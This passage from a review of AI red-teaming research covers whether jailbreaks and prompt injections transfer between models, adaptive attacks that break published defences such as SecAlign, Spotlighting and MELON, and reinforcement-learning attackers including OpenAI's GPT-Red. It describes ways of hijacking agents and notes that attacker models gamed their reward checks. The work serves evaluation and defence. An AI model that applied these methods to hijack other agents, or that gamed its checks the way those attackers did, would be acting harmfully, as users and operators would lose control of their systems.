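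In other respects, a real target could be easier to audit. It might never have been trained against confessing, and the *AuditBench* models without that training often revealed their behaviour when asked. It might also be unaware of its unwanted behaviour, in which case it would have nothing to confess but no reason to act differently in front of an auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which of their four groups best represents future models, and they advise testing tools on many kinds of target. Their main results also come from a single base model, so even the ranking of the tools might change on another.

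## Replaying attacks: does success on one target predict success on another?

Testers who find an attack that works usually try it on the next model. This would be especially useful if attacks developed on a cooperative model, where successes come easily, reliably worked on a resistant one. An attack transfers if it succeeds against a target other than the one it was developed on.

In 2023, the inventors of GCG reported that character strings found on a few open models could jailbreak many others. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested this claim on 13 open models. They searched for strings on Vicuna and Guanaco, a similar model, then measured how much adding each string to a request raised the ASR. The average gain was zero on versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, whose developers had all used preference optimisation, which trains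 a model on comparisons between better and worse answers.

Searching for strings directly on the preference-trained models didn't solve the problem. Strings made for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 raised its ASR by only four percentage points on average, and strings made for the 7-billion-parameter version didn't reliably work on that version. Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find universal strings, not that such strings are impossible. They studied one kind of attack on models that are now old, so later researchers had to test whether more varied attacks transfer better.

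### A competition against 13 models

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected attacks through a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In each of 41 scenarios, an AI agent was partway through a job for a user, such as sorting email or fixing code, and the participant controlled one piece of text the agent would read. The participant had to get the agent to take a specific harmful action without revealing this in its final reply. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a judge model checked the reply.

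The participants succeeded 8,648 times. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers would probably do worse, because participants could see the agent's whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to aim for.

Dziemian and colleagues then took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and ran each one once on all 13 models and two others.

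| Attacks that had beaten | Number | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12–69% on other models |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% on Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The 44–81% range runs from the target model where Opus's attacks worked least often to the one where they worked most often. The success rate on each model comes from at most 44 attacks, so its margin of error is more than ten percentage points either way.

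Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit fundamental weaknesses many models share, while attacks on vulnerable models often rely on simpler tricks. They also published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but not on any closed model. The 95 don't show how often attacks on Qwen fail to transfer, because the researchers selected them for failing on the closed models.

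Attacks often failed when replayed, even on the same model they had originally succeeded against. Replays succeeded at least 50% of the time on the Claude and GPT models, and about as often on several weaker ones. A 60% success rate on a new target may therefore be as high as the attack's success rate when replayed on its original target.

These repeats also make Opus look slightly weaker in the replays than it was. About 67 of the 2,679 attacks worked on it (2.5%), but at least 22 of those were probably attacks that had already worked on Opus. That leaves at most about 45 successes among the 2,635 attacks from other models, or less than 2%.

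### Why transfer can look one-sided

Korgul and colleagues found a similar pattern in TRAP, their test of web agents. On average, 82.5% of the attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on any one of the other five models. For attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1, the average was 39.1%. They conclude that attackers can develop attacks on the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones.

But Korgul and colleagues didn't develop their attacks on any of the six models. They wrote one set of 630 and ran all of it on each model, and on a shared set like this, some asymmetry is a matter of arithmetic. Let P(A) be the share of attacks that work on model A, and P(B|A) the share of A's successes that also work on model B. The attacks that work on both models are the same whichever model one starts from, so:

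P(B|A) · P(A) = P(A|B) · P(B)

If the two models have different ASRs, the two transfer rates have to differ as well, and the model with fewer successes always has the higher rate. GPT-5's ASR was 13%, DeepSeek's was 43%, and 88.8% of GPT-5's successes also worked on DeepSeek. The rate in the other direction should therefore be about 0.888 × 0.13 / 0.43, or 27%. The published rate is 26.0%, and the small difference comes from rounding, as the number of attacks in each group shows:

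| | Worked on DeepSeek-R1 | Failed on DeepSeek-R1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on GPT-5 | 71 | 9 | 80 |
| Failed on GPT-5 | 202 | 348 | 550 |
| Total | 273 | 357 | 630 |

The 71 attacks that worked on both models are 88.8% of GPT-5's 80 successes but only 26.0% of DeepSeek's 273.

A fairer measure is the lift, which is how many times more likely an attack is to work on B if it worked on A:

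lift = P(B|A) / P(B)

Attacks work on DeepSeek 43.3% of the time overall, but 88.8% of the time if they also work on GPT-5, a lift of 2.05. Attacks work on GPT-5 12.7% of the time overall and 26.0% of the time if they also work on DeepSeek, which is the same lift. Lift is always equal in both directions because it is the share of attacks that work on both models divided by the product of the two models' overall attack success rates. By this measure, success on DeepSeek, the weaker model, predicts success on GPT-5 as well as the reverse.

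The averages for all six models follow the same logic:

| Source model | ASR | Average share of its successes that worked on another model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13% | 82.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 70.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20% | 68.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 39.1% |

In Korgul and colleagues' results, transferability correlates with a low ASR, whatever the cause. They describe this as a correlation with robustness, but Llama 4 Maverick ranks second for transferability even though its low ASR is probably due in part to getting lost before it reached the attack.

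A lift of 2.05 still means that the same attacks tend to work on both models, though the wording of the attacks may not be the reason. Of GPT-5's 80 successes, 77 used a planted button instead of a link. If half of the 630 attacks used buttons, as the design implies, about 61% of the button attacks worked on DeepSeek. The high share of buttons among GPT-5's successes would then by itself raise the expected transfer rate from 43% to about 59%. Some of the remaining increase could come from tasks that were easy to attack on both models.

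A vulnerable model can still be useful for screening attacks. A tester who ran all 630 attacks on DeepSeek and kept only the 273 that worked would discard more than half of them and still have 71 of the 80 that work on GPT-5. The tester would lose the other nine, which GPT-5's developer would want to know about. About three-quarters of the attacks kept would fail on GPT-5, so DeepSeek's 43% would be a very poor estimate of GPT-5's ASR.

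### What the competition adds

The formula doesn't explain the competition's results, because the two rates come from different sets of attacks and arithmetic alone doesn't make either one higher. The rate from Opus to Qwen is based on 44 attacks that had beaten Opus, and the rate from Qwen to Opus is based on 276 that had beaten Qwen.

Comparing the two rates is still misleading, since almost everything fails on Opus. Comparing attacks from different sources on the same target makes more sense. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1% of the attacks that beat Qwen worked, compared to at least 44% of those that beat Opus. Opus and Sonnet come from the same company and may share weaknesses, but the pattern also holds for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition. The full set of attacks worked on it 16% of the time, while those that beat Opus worked at least 44% of the time. This is good evidence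 that the attacks that beat Opus were stronger.

It's less clear how the attacks that beat Opus became stronger. Participants could switch between models, and Dziemian and colleagues warn that reusing successful strategies may have inflated the transfer rates. Someone could have refined an attack on Gemini and then used it to beat Opus, and the replay would count it as an attack on Opus. The 44 attacks may therefore be the ones that survived trials on many models, rather than ones developed against a resistant model from the start.

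Scenario difficulty could also affect how often replayed attacks succeed. In the competition's two main rounds, attacks on Opus succeeded in only 13 of 37 scenarios, and each replay used the attack's original scenario. If those 13 were the easiest, the attacks that worked on Opus would succeed more often on every model even if they were no better written than the others. Comparing attacks from different source models within the same scenario would show whether scenario difficulty explains the difference.

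The attacks are also less varied than their number suggests. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One person submitted 63 near-copies of an attack that described the agent's situation as a simulation, across 21 scenarios and nine models.

### The same model with and without a defence

The competition's models differed in many ways besides how well they resisted attacks. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two more closely matched models: the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and SecAlign, a version Meta trained to ignore instructions planted in data. The researchers trained a small language model to write injections that work on one of these targets, had it write a fixed set of attacks for 100 new goals, and ran that set on both.

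| Attacks developed on | Success on ordinary Llama | Success on SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 99% | 4% |
| SecAlign | 99% | 82% |

The second set of attacks succeeded against SecAlign more than four times out of five, but a tester who had only the first set would conclude that it was almost immune to prompt injection. Attacks developed on SecAlign worked just as well on the undefended model, so in this case the attacker lost nothing by working on the harder target.

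A target can also be too hard to learn from. Shilov and colleagues built a defence that limits the model's attention to untrusted text. An attacker trained against Llama with this defence never beat it during training, so it got almost no feedback about what worked. Its attacks succeeded 72% of the time on ordinary Llama and 6% of the time on SecAlign, so they did worse overall than attacks developed on SecAlign.

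Attacks developed on a defended model may still fail on other companies' models. The researchers repeated the experiment with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. When the targets used a medium amount of reasoning, attacks developed on the version defended with SecAlign succeeded 91% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but never on GPT-5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Shilov and colleagues point out that these failures don't show that GPT-5 or Haiku is robust, because nobody had adapted the attacks to them.

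### When few attacks beat more than one model

Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, found much less transfer. The attacks came from a public contest, with $6,500 in prizes, to trick an AI payment agent at a simulated bank. Uchibeke replayed nearly all of the contest attacks on 14 models, including those that had failed, whereas Dziemian and colleagues replayed only attacks that had already succeeded.

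The contest had five levels. At Levels 2 to 4, the bank's rules allowed payments only to certain recipients, and an attack beat a model if the model paid anyone else. Uchibeke replayed the 2,809 attacks from these levels in two ways, sending either only the attacker's last message or the attacker's whole series of messages:

| Models beaten | Last message only | Whole series |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,799 attacks | 2,736 attacks |
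| One | 10 | 33 |
| Two | 0 | 28 |
| Three | 0 | 8 |
| Four | 0 | 3 |
| Five | 0 | 1 |

No attack succeeded against more than five of the 14 models. Uchibeke concludes that a company could probably escape a known attack by switching to a different model, but that switching would not protect the company from attacks in general.

These results conflict with TRAP's less than they seem to, because success was so rare. With the whole series of messages, the attacks succeeded in 130 of about 37,500 tests, or 0.35%. An attack that succeeded against one model had about a 9% chance of succeeding against any particular other model. That chance is low, but it is much higher than a randomly chosen attack's. The lift is about 27, far higher than the lift between GPT-5 and DeepSeek.

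Most of that lift comes from 103 attacks in which the attacker's messages included a forged record showing that the bank had already verified the recipient. These attacks produced 111 of the 130 successes, but they worked on only seven of the 14 models. They almost always failed when Uchibeke sent only the last message, so a tester who saves only that message may lose the part of the attack that works.

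Attacks transferred much more easily at Level 5, where the agent had no permission to make payments. Its instructions still told it to use the payment tool and said that a guard would intercept the payment. Of the 853 attacks at this level, 386 succeeded against at least one model and 13 succeeded against thirteen models. Uchibeke attributes the easier transfer to the instruction, not to the quality of the attacks. A tester who develops attacks on a target that has been told to comply could easily mistake them for attacks that work on any model.

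The definition of success had a similar effect at Level 4, where 809 of the 1,293 attacks got all 14 models to request a payment, but always to a recipient the rules allowed. If Uchibeke had counted every payment request as a success, most of the attacks would have looked universal.

Uchibeke founded a company that develops a product for blocking unauthorised payments, and the study also tested that product. The figures above come from runs without it, and a program counted the payments, so a biased judge isn't a concern. But each test ran only once, and 67 of the 140 successes at Levels 2 to 4 came from a single participant's session. Another contest could produce quite different results if someone found a better trick.

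### The same model in different software

An attack can stop working even if the model stays the same. An AI agent is a model plus the software that gives it instructions and tools and carries out its commands. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested prompt injections on agents that work through a computer's command line. Their main experiments used simple software that lets the model run one command at a time. They then repeated combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI.

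Only 102 of 456 repeats (22.4%) succeeded. The rate ranged from 9.3% for GPT-5-Nano in Codex CLI to 35.7% for Gemini 3 Flash in Claude Code. For GPT-4o-mini, 90 of the combinations ran in both tools, with similar success rates (22.2% and 17.8%).

The failure of the other attacks does not show that the new software stopped them all. The researchers chose these combinations because the attack had worked before, and some would probably have failed on a second try even in the original software, as many of the competition's attacks did. Some models also struggled with the new tools. GPT-4o-mini completed only 13.6% of the users' tasks in Codex CLI, so it may have been unable to carry out some of the attacks.

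A model's settings can also affect whether an attack succeeds. In Shilov and colleagues' experiments, one set of attacks developed on GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 98% of the time when the model used little reasoning, but 47% of the time when it used a medium amount. A tester who replays an attack therefore needs to record the software and settings as well as the model's name.

### Predicting which attacks will transfer

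Attacks can transfer better from a weaker model to a stronger one than the other way around. *The Trojan Example* (2025) tested a jailbreak that disguises the request, sometimes by encoding it, inside a template for the model to fill in. Versions developed on the small Llama 3 8B succeeded 93% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is far more capable. Versions developed on stronger models such as GPT-4o did badly on Llama, succeeding as little as 17% of the time. They usually failed because Llama couldn't decode the request and produced nonsense, not because it refused. Developing the attack on Llama had led to simpler disguises that every model could follow.

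A target's size doesn't reliably predict whether a replayed attack will succeed either. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) developed attacks on open models of different sizes and allowed four tries for each. Among three models with 8, 20 and 70 billion parameters, attacks developed on the other two succeeded least often on the 20-billion one. Attacks from the 8-billion model succeeded 64% of the time on the 70-billion model but only 16% of the time on the 20-billion one. Attacks from the 70-billion model succeeded 92% of the time on the 8-billion model and 8% of the time on the 20-billion one.

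Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for better predictors of transfer. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models and collected ten responses to each prompt from each model. They defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as the average score a judge gave those ten responses, so a prompt that worked every time counted as stronger than one that worked once. They also measured how similar two models are by checking whether harmless prompts with similar internal representations in one model also have similar representations in the other.

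For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues calculated how well a jailbreak's strength on one predicted whether it would work on the other. Their measure is the chance that a random jailbreak that works on the second model was stronger on the first than a random one that fails on the second. Unlike a raw transfer rate, this doesn't automatically rise when the second model is easier to attack. Strength was generally a better predictor when the models were more similar. No pair of very similar models had poor transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had good transfer. The results are averaged over the two directions for each pair, so they can't show whether attacks transfer better from resisting models to willing ones than the reverse.

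They then tested whether similarity causes transfer. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions, while the imitator kept its own refusals of harmful ones. This made the two models more similar internally, and attacks developed on the imitator then worked better on the model it had copied. A tester who can't develop attacks on a closed model could use the same method to build a more useful stand-in, without getting any harmful answers from the original.

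## Attacks developed against the resisting target itself

Replaying old attacks shows only how well a target resists those attacks. A real attacker whose first attempt fails can read the target's answer, change the attack and try again, so a low attack success rate in a replay may not hold once someone develops attacks against that target. Testers imitate this process with adaptive attacks, which they revise based on how the target responds.

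### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero. SecAlign's developers, for example, reported 2%, and Data Sentinel's reported that it missed almost no attacks. Such tests typically replay a fixed list of known attacks, or run a general-purpose attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead chose whichever method seemed most likely to break each one:

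| Defence | What it does | Success under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective instruction found by automated search | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Every case tested |
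| SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters suspicious text | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether incoming text distracts a second model from a simple task | Over 80% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76–95% |

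The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four filters come from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and those for MELON come from tests with Llama 3.3 70B. The Data Sentinel figure measures how accurately the model did the attacker's task instead of the user's. The tests differ too much to rank the defences.

None of the attack methods was new. Against defences that protect AI agents, the researchers mostly used a search in which a language model wrote variations on earlier attempts, the target responded, and a critic model rated each attempt from 1 to 10. The language model then varied the most promising attempts in the next round. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario, but it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

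For most of the other defences, the researchers trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning, with 32 sessions of five tries at each goal. The attacker could read the part of the defence's paper that explained how the defence worked. The researchers also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

MELON is a defence that compares what an agent does with and without the user's request. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON attributes that action to text planted by an attacker. The search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON works. When the researchers added that information, the search found injections that take effect only in the run with the user's request, and its success rate rose to 95%.

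The results for models with no added defence are the most useful for comparing willing and resisting targets:

| Target | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| SecAlign (trained from Llama 3.3 70B) | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

SecAlign looks almost as safe as GPT-5 Mini under the fixed attack, but the search breaks it almost as easily as it breaks the Llama model SecAlign came from. SecAlign's training still made the attack harder, more than doubling the median number of queries the search needed to succeed. The medians leave out scenarios that the search never broke, so they understate how hard GPT-5 Mini was to attack.

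A resisting target can also make a weak defence look strong. When Nasr and colleagues added Spotlighting, the fixed attack succeeded 1% of the time on SecAlign and never on GPT-5 Mini. On Gemini it succeeded 28% of the time, compared to 30% without Spotlighting, so most of the apparent protection on SecAlign and GPT-5 Mini came from the models themselves.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences add no robustness. Their figures support this for three of the four models, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. They expect a larger budget to break GPT-5 Mini too, and note that results vary a lot between runs, so the difference could be luck. A weak defence might also help more on a target that already resists.

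They also left out defences that make an agent plan all its steps before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, planted text can't change a plan the agent has already made, so the attacks would have failed. Such defences only suit tasks that an agent can plan in advance, but a study that leaves them out doesn't show that every possible defence fails.

The strength of an adaptive attack matters as much as the fact that it adapts. *Learning to Inject* (2026) describes an attacker, also trained by reinforcement learning, that needs less access to the target and fewer queries than some rival methods. It succeeded 21.88% of the time on SecAlign, where template-based attacks never succeeded. Published success rates for SecAlign therefore include 2%, 22% and 96%. The tests used different goals, but each rate reflects the attacker at least as much as the model.

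### Earlier versions of the same lesson

Researchers had already seen this with image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after small changes to it. Leading conferences published many defences that other researchers then broke with variants of known attacks. Training a classifier on a fixed set of altered pictures protected it only until attackers adapted. Generating new attacks against the classifier as it learned worked better, but still protected it only against the kinds of attack used in training.

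Simple algorithms attack image classifiers far better than people can, but people are still often better than algorithms at attacking language models. On the 29 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues gave to both, at least one human competitor succeeded every time, while the search algorithm succeeded on 69%. But this compares many people with a single run of an algorithm. The best of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the algorithm.

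Li, Han and colleagues found a similar gap between people and automated attacks in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024). They gave experienced red-teamers 30 minutes each to jailbreak a defended model through an ordinary chat window. Against two of the defences, six automated attacks together succeeded on 8.3% and 10.0% of requests, while people succeeded on 51.7% and 75.4%. Against a third, commercial defence, automated attacks had a reported success rate of 0%, while people succeeded 70.4% of the time.

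Li and colleagues warn against attributing these differences simply to whether the attacker was a person or a machine. The automated attacks had only one turn, while people could take as many as they liked, and about 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one. The defences may have failed mainly because nobody had tested them on longer conversations.

### How much effort is realistic?

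Nasr and colleagues ignore how much effort an attack takes because they want to know only whether anyone can break a defence. They follow the tradition in computer security of assuming a well-resourced attacker who knows how the system works.

A developer could fairly reply that few attackers of a real product get 800 tries with feedback on each. The company can limit how often someone sends requests and ban suspicious accounts. Someone who plants an injection on a web page usually can't see how the agent responded, let alone the filter's confidence score, which Nasr and colleagues used in their search. They accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

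But the attacks in their experiments took modest effort. For every combination of model and defence, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110. An attacker can often practise on a private account for the same product, and nobody can limit the number of tries on an open-weight model that the attacker has downloaded.

Part of this disagreement comes from reporting either the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, when both are needed. The AI company Reflection gives both for Beam, its first open-weight model, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan, a security company, tested Beam with an automated attacker called Shade that could make up to 200 attempts at each scenario.

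Individual attempts rarely succeeded in any of the areas tested, but Shade eventually succeeded in most of the scenarios on cyberattacks, influence operations, general harmful content and prompt injection. It succeeded in fewer than half of the biological and chemical scenarios.

Both can be true because a low success rate per attempt can add up to a high one over many attempts. If every attempt had an independent 0.35% chance of success, 200 attempts at each scenario would break about half of the scenarios. Shade's attempts aren't independent, because it learns from its failures, so this calculation is only an illustration.

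The success rate per attempt also depends on how the attacker searches. Shade deliberately explores many approaches that fail, which lowers its rate even if it helps Shade break more scenarios. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with the PromptGuard filter, compared to 9.3% without it. The filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. Competitors won prizes for shortening successful attacks, so many submissions probably came from people who had already found one that worked, which would raise the rate.

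Which number matters more depends on what the attacker wants. Someone seeking instructions for a weapon needs only one good answer and can discard 199 refusals, so the share of scenarios broken is closer to the real risk. Someone who sends a poisoned email to one person may get a single chance. The danger then depends on how reliably the best attack they could prepare in advance would work, which neither number measures. To measure it, a tester would have to rerun the finished attack several times.

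A fixed attack can miss vulnerabilities. Reflection also tested Beam with one fixed injection, which succeeded in 3.1% of episodes on one set of tasks and 3.6% on another. Adding a short policy to the agent's instructions reduced these rates to 0.3% and zero. Reflection correctly says these results apply only to that attack, since Shade found a working injection in most of its scenarios. Shade may also have understated the risk, because its developers trained its injection attacker against Claude models rather than Beam.

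### Why a very resistant target is hard to learn from

Reinforcement learning can produce an attacker specialised in a particular target. The attacker model writes an attack, the target responds, and training makes attacks that earn high rewards more likely. This only works if some attacks earn higher rewards than others.

Many of these projects use an algorithm called GRPO, which has the attacker write a group of attacks for the same goal and compares each one with the rest of the group. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, give the calculation:

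advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + a small constant)

A positive advantage makes the attacker more likely to write something similar again. If every attack in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the attacker learns nothing. Suppose that a success earns 1 and a failure 0, and that each of eight independent attacks succeeds with probability p. The chance that the group contains at least one success and one failure is:

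1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

| Chance that one attack succeeds (p) | Groups the attacker can learn from |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 7.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% |

An attacker learns as little from a target that almost always complies as from one that almost never does. With the compliant target, crude attacks earn the same reward as clever ones, so training doesn't push the attacker toward better attacks. This fits the Llama and SecAlign results in the previous section, where an attacker trained on the undefended model learned attacks that almost always failed on the defended one.

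*PISmith* (2026) explains that RL-Hammer, a 2025 method for training prompt injection attackers, deals with the shortage of successful attacks by training on several targets at once, including easier ones. An attack that beats only the easier target still earns some reward, which gives the attacker a starting point for the harder one.

Shilov and colleagues used this recipe for their attackers. When the main target was a version of Llama 3.3 70B, the easy target was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The attacker went through 310 goals 40 times and wrote eight attacks for each goal every time, or about 99,000 attacks in all.

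An easy target can't help an attacker that never learns to beat the hard one. The attacker that never beat Shilov and colleagues' own defence could learn only from its successes on the easy target, which may be why its finished attacks rarely worked on SecAlign. *PISmith*, which proposes a rival method, also found RL-Hammer less effective on harder tests, such as those with long documents.

*Active Attacks* (2025) tackles the opposite problem, a target that keeps rewarding the same attacks. While training the attacker, the researchers periodically gave the target more safety training. Attacks that used to work stopped earning rewards, so the attacker had to look for unexplored weaknesses. They report that success rates in their comparison with earlier methods rose more than 400-fold. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, the earlier rate must have been below 0.25%, so the ratio is large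 largely because the baseline was very weak.

### Does a stronger training target produce better attacks?

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft reported in June 2026 that training against a relatively strong target produced attacks that were more effective and transferred better to other models. They therefore chose GPT-4.1 as the target. Because successes against a strong target are scarce, a judge model graded each answer on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of passing or failing it. Another score rewarded the attacker for staying on its goal and following its strategy, so the attacker could learn even when the target refused.

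The paper's best attacker, a 14-billion-parameter model allowed up to five turns with the target, succeeded on 91% of *HarmBench* requests against GPT-4.1. It also succeeded on 82–89% against three smaller models it had never trained on. This transfer is impressive, but it doesn't establish that training against the stronger target was the reason. The paper's main results don't include an otherwise identical attacker trained on a weaker target, and the three new models may have been easier to attack than GPT-4.1.

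In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter attacker against three open models in turn and found no consistent pattern. For the kinds of goal used in training, attackers trained against another model carried over less well to Gemma 3 than to Qwen3, but this difference disappeared for new kinds of goal. They didn't measure which of the three training targets resisted most, so their results neither confirm nor refute Microsoft's finding.

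Shilov and colleagues' comparison of Llama and SecAlign is still the best evidence that training against a resisting target helps, because the two models differ in little except the defence.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested whether a willing model makes a good attacker, and found that it mostly doesn't. Against GPT-4.1, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed succeeded on about 14% of *HarmBench* requests, and the best uncensored model succeeded on 55%. An attacker has to learn what works on its target, which it can't do just by having its refusals removed.

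As training went on, even their trained attackers converged on a narrow set of ways to frame a request. Such an attacker can achieve a high success rate while missing most of a target's weaknesses.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's attempt to avoid this narrowness is the largest so far. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker model that the company trained from GPT-5.5, with about as much computing power as it spends on the later training of its main models. GPT-Red learns by self-play, which means that attacker and defender train against each other. One round goes as follows:

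1. The system chooses a task, such as searching a company's files, and a defender model to carry it out.
2. It chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as a search result, and gives the attacker a goal, such as stealing a password.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies what happened and revises the draft as often as it has time for.
4. Automated checks reject the final attack if it breaks the rules, in which case it earns nothing.
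5. The defender comes across the attack in the middle of its task and carries on from there.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it can't do well by refusing everything.
7. The training updates both models.

Trying out drafts of an attack on the target helps a lot. In a test, an attacker with no special training did better by revising one attack over many queries than by spending the same number of queries on unrelated attempts.

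The validity checks matter because reinforcement learning rewards an attacker for cheating as much as for finding a real attack. An attacker could, for example, alter a part of the simulated environment that no outsider could reach, so the checks restrict the attack to its assigned place and format. For jailbreaks, they reject requests that already contain the harmful material and only ask the defender to translate it.

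Nasr and colleagues had seen an attacker cheat in a similar way, by repeating a phrase many times so that the target was likely to echo it. This earned a high score but showed nothing about the defence. OpenAI's attackers also exploited ambiguous rules. In one case, the defender's instructions banned Unicode symbols. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the grading program counted that answer as a violation.

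Wallace and colleagues first tried simpler versions of the training. When they trained only the attacker, it became good mainly at beating the defender it trained against and did worse against others. A fixed defender keeps its weaknesses, so an attacker can keep exploiting any it finds. In self-play, the defender learns too, so it fixes the weakness and the attacker has to find another. The attacker's success rate dipped each time this happened and then recovered.

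Self-play against a single defender still often produced a narrow range of attacks. The researchers therefore used many defenders, including some highly robust to different types of attack, so that no single trick would work on all of them. In one early run with nine defenders, attacks that had beaten one often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to each. Low transfer therefore isn't always a sign of a poor attacker.

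The finished GPT-Red was clearly better than its predecessors at attacking difficult targets. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red did about equally well on the easy ones, but GPT-Red went on to succeed at harder ones after GPT-5.5 got stuck. A test with only easy targets would not have shown this difference.

GPT-Red also successfully attacked a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red persuaded the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. This partly answers the objection that attackers of real products can't practise.

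The researchers also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on other versions of GPT, including older ones. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. This agrees with other evidence that attacks developed on resisting targets keep working on weaker ones. But older models are easier to attack anyway, and the comparison didn't include attacks developed on the older models.

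### Testing a model with the attacker that trained it

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then used GPT-Red to test it. In scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, GPT-Red could query the model and revise its attacks, but its success rate was below 4%. The rate had fallen with each model since GPT-5.3.

GPT-5.6 may have learned to recognise GPT-Red's typical attacks, in which case it would do worse against other attackers. R2D2 is a precedent, since adversarial training against GCG gave it little protection against TAP.

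To guard against this, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also excluded from training one set of tasks in each area, such as web search, and all attacks on coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. Its resistance therefore extended beyond its training examples, but a substantial share of the strongest attacks still appeared to work. Some of these apparent successes may be grading errors, which the researchers say affect all their tests.

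These tests change the attacks and the tasks, but GPT-Red still wrote the attacks. The tests with attacks from other sources are less demanding. None of the human attacks from the competition worked on GPT-5.6, and the one recorded success was a grading error. But those were fixed attacks developed on older models, and Nasr and colleagues' results show that a perfect score against fixed attacks can mean little. GPT-5.6 also did much better than GPT-5.1 on a set of tests for attacks that override a developer's instructions, but GPT-Red had generated five of the six categories.

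The 4% figure is also an average across attempts. If it applied equally to every scenario and the attempts were independent, 50 attempts would break 87% of the scenarios. The true share could be much lower if the successes came from a few vulnerable scenarios. OpenAI made the test harder for the model than real use in one respect, by leaving out the filters and other safeguards that surround its products.

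The order of training favours the defender, which moved second in Nasr and colleagues' terms. The strongest model GPT-Red trained against was GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red could still revise each attack during the test, but it could not learn beforehand from thousands of attempts on GPT-5.6.

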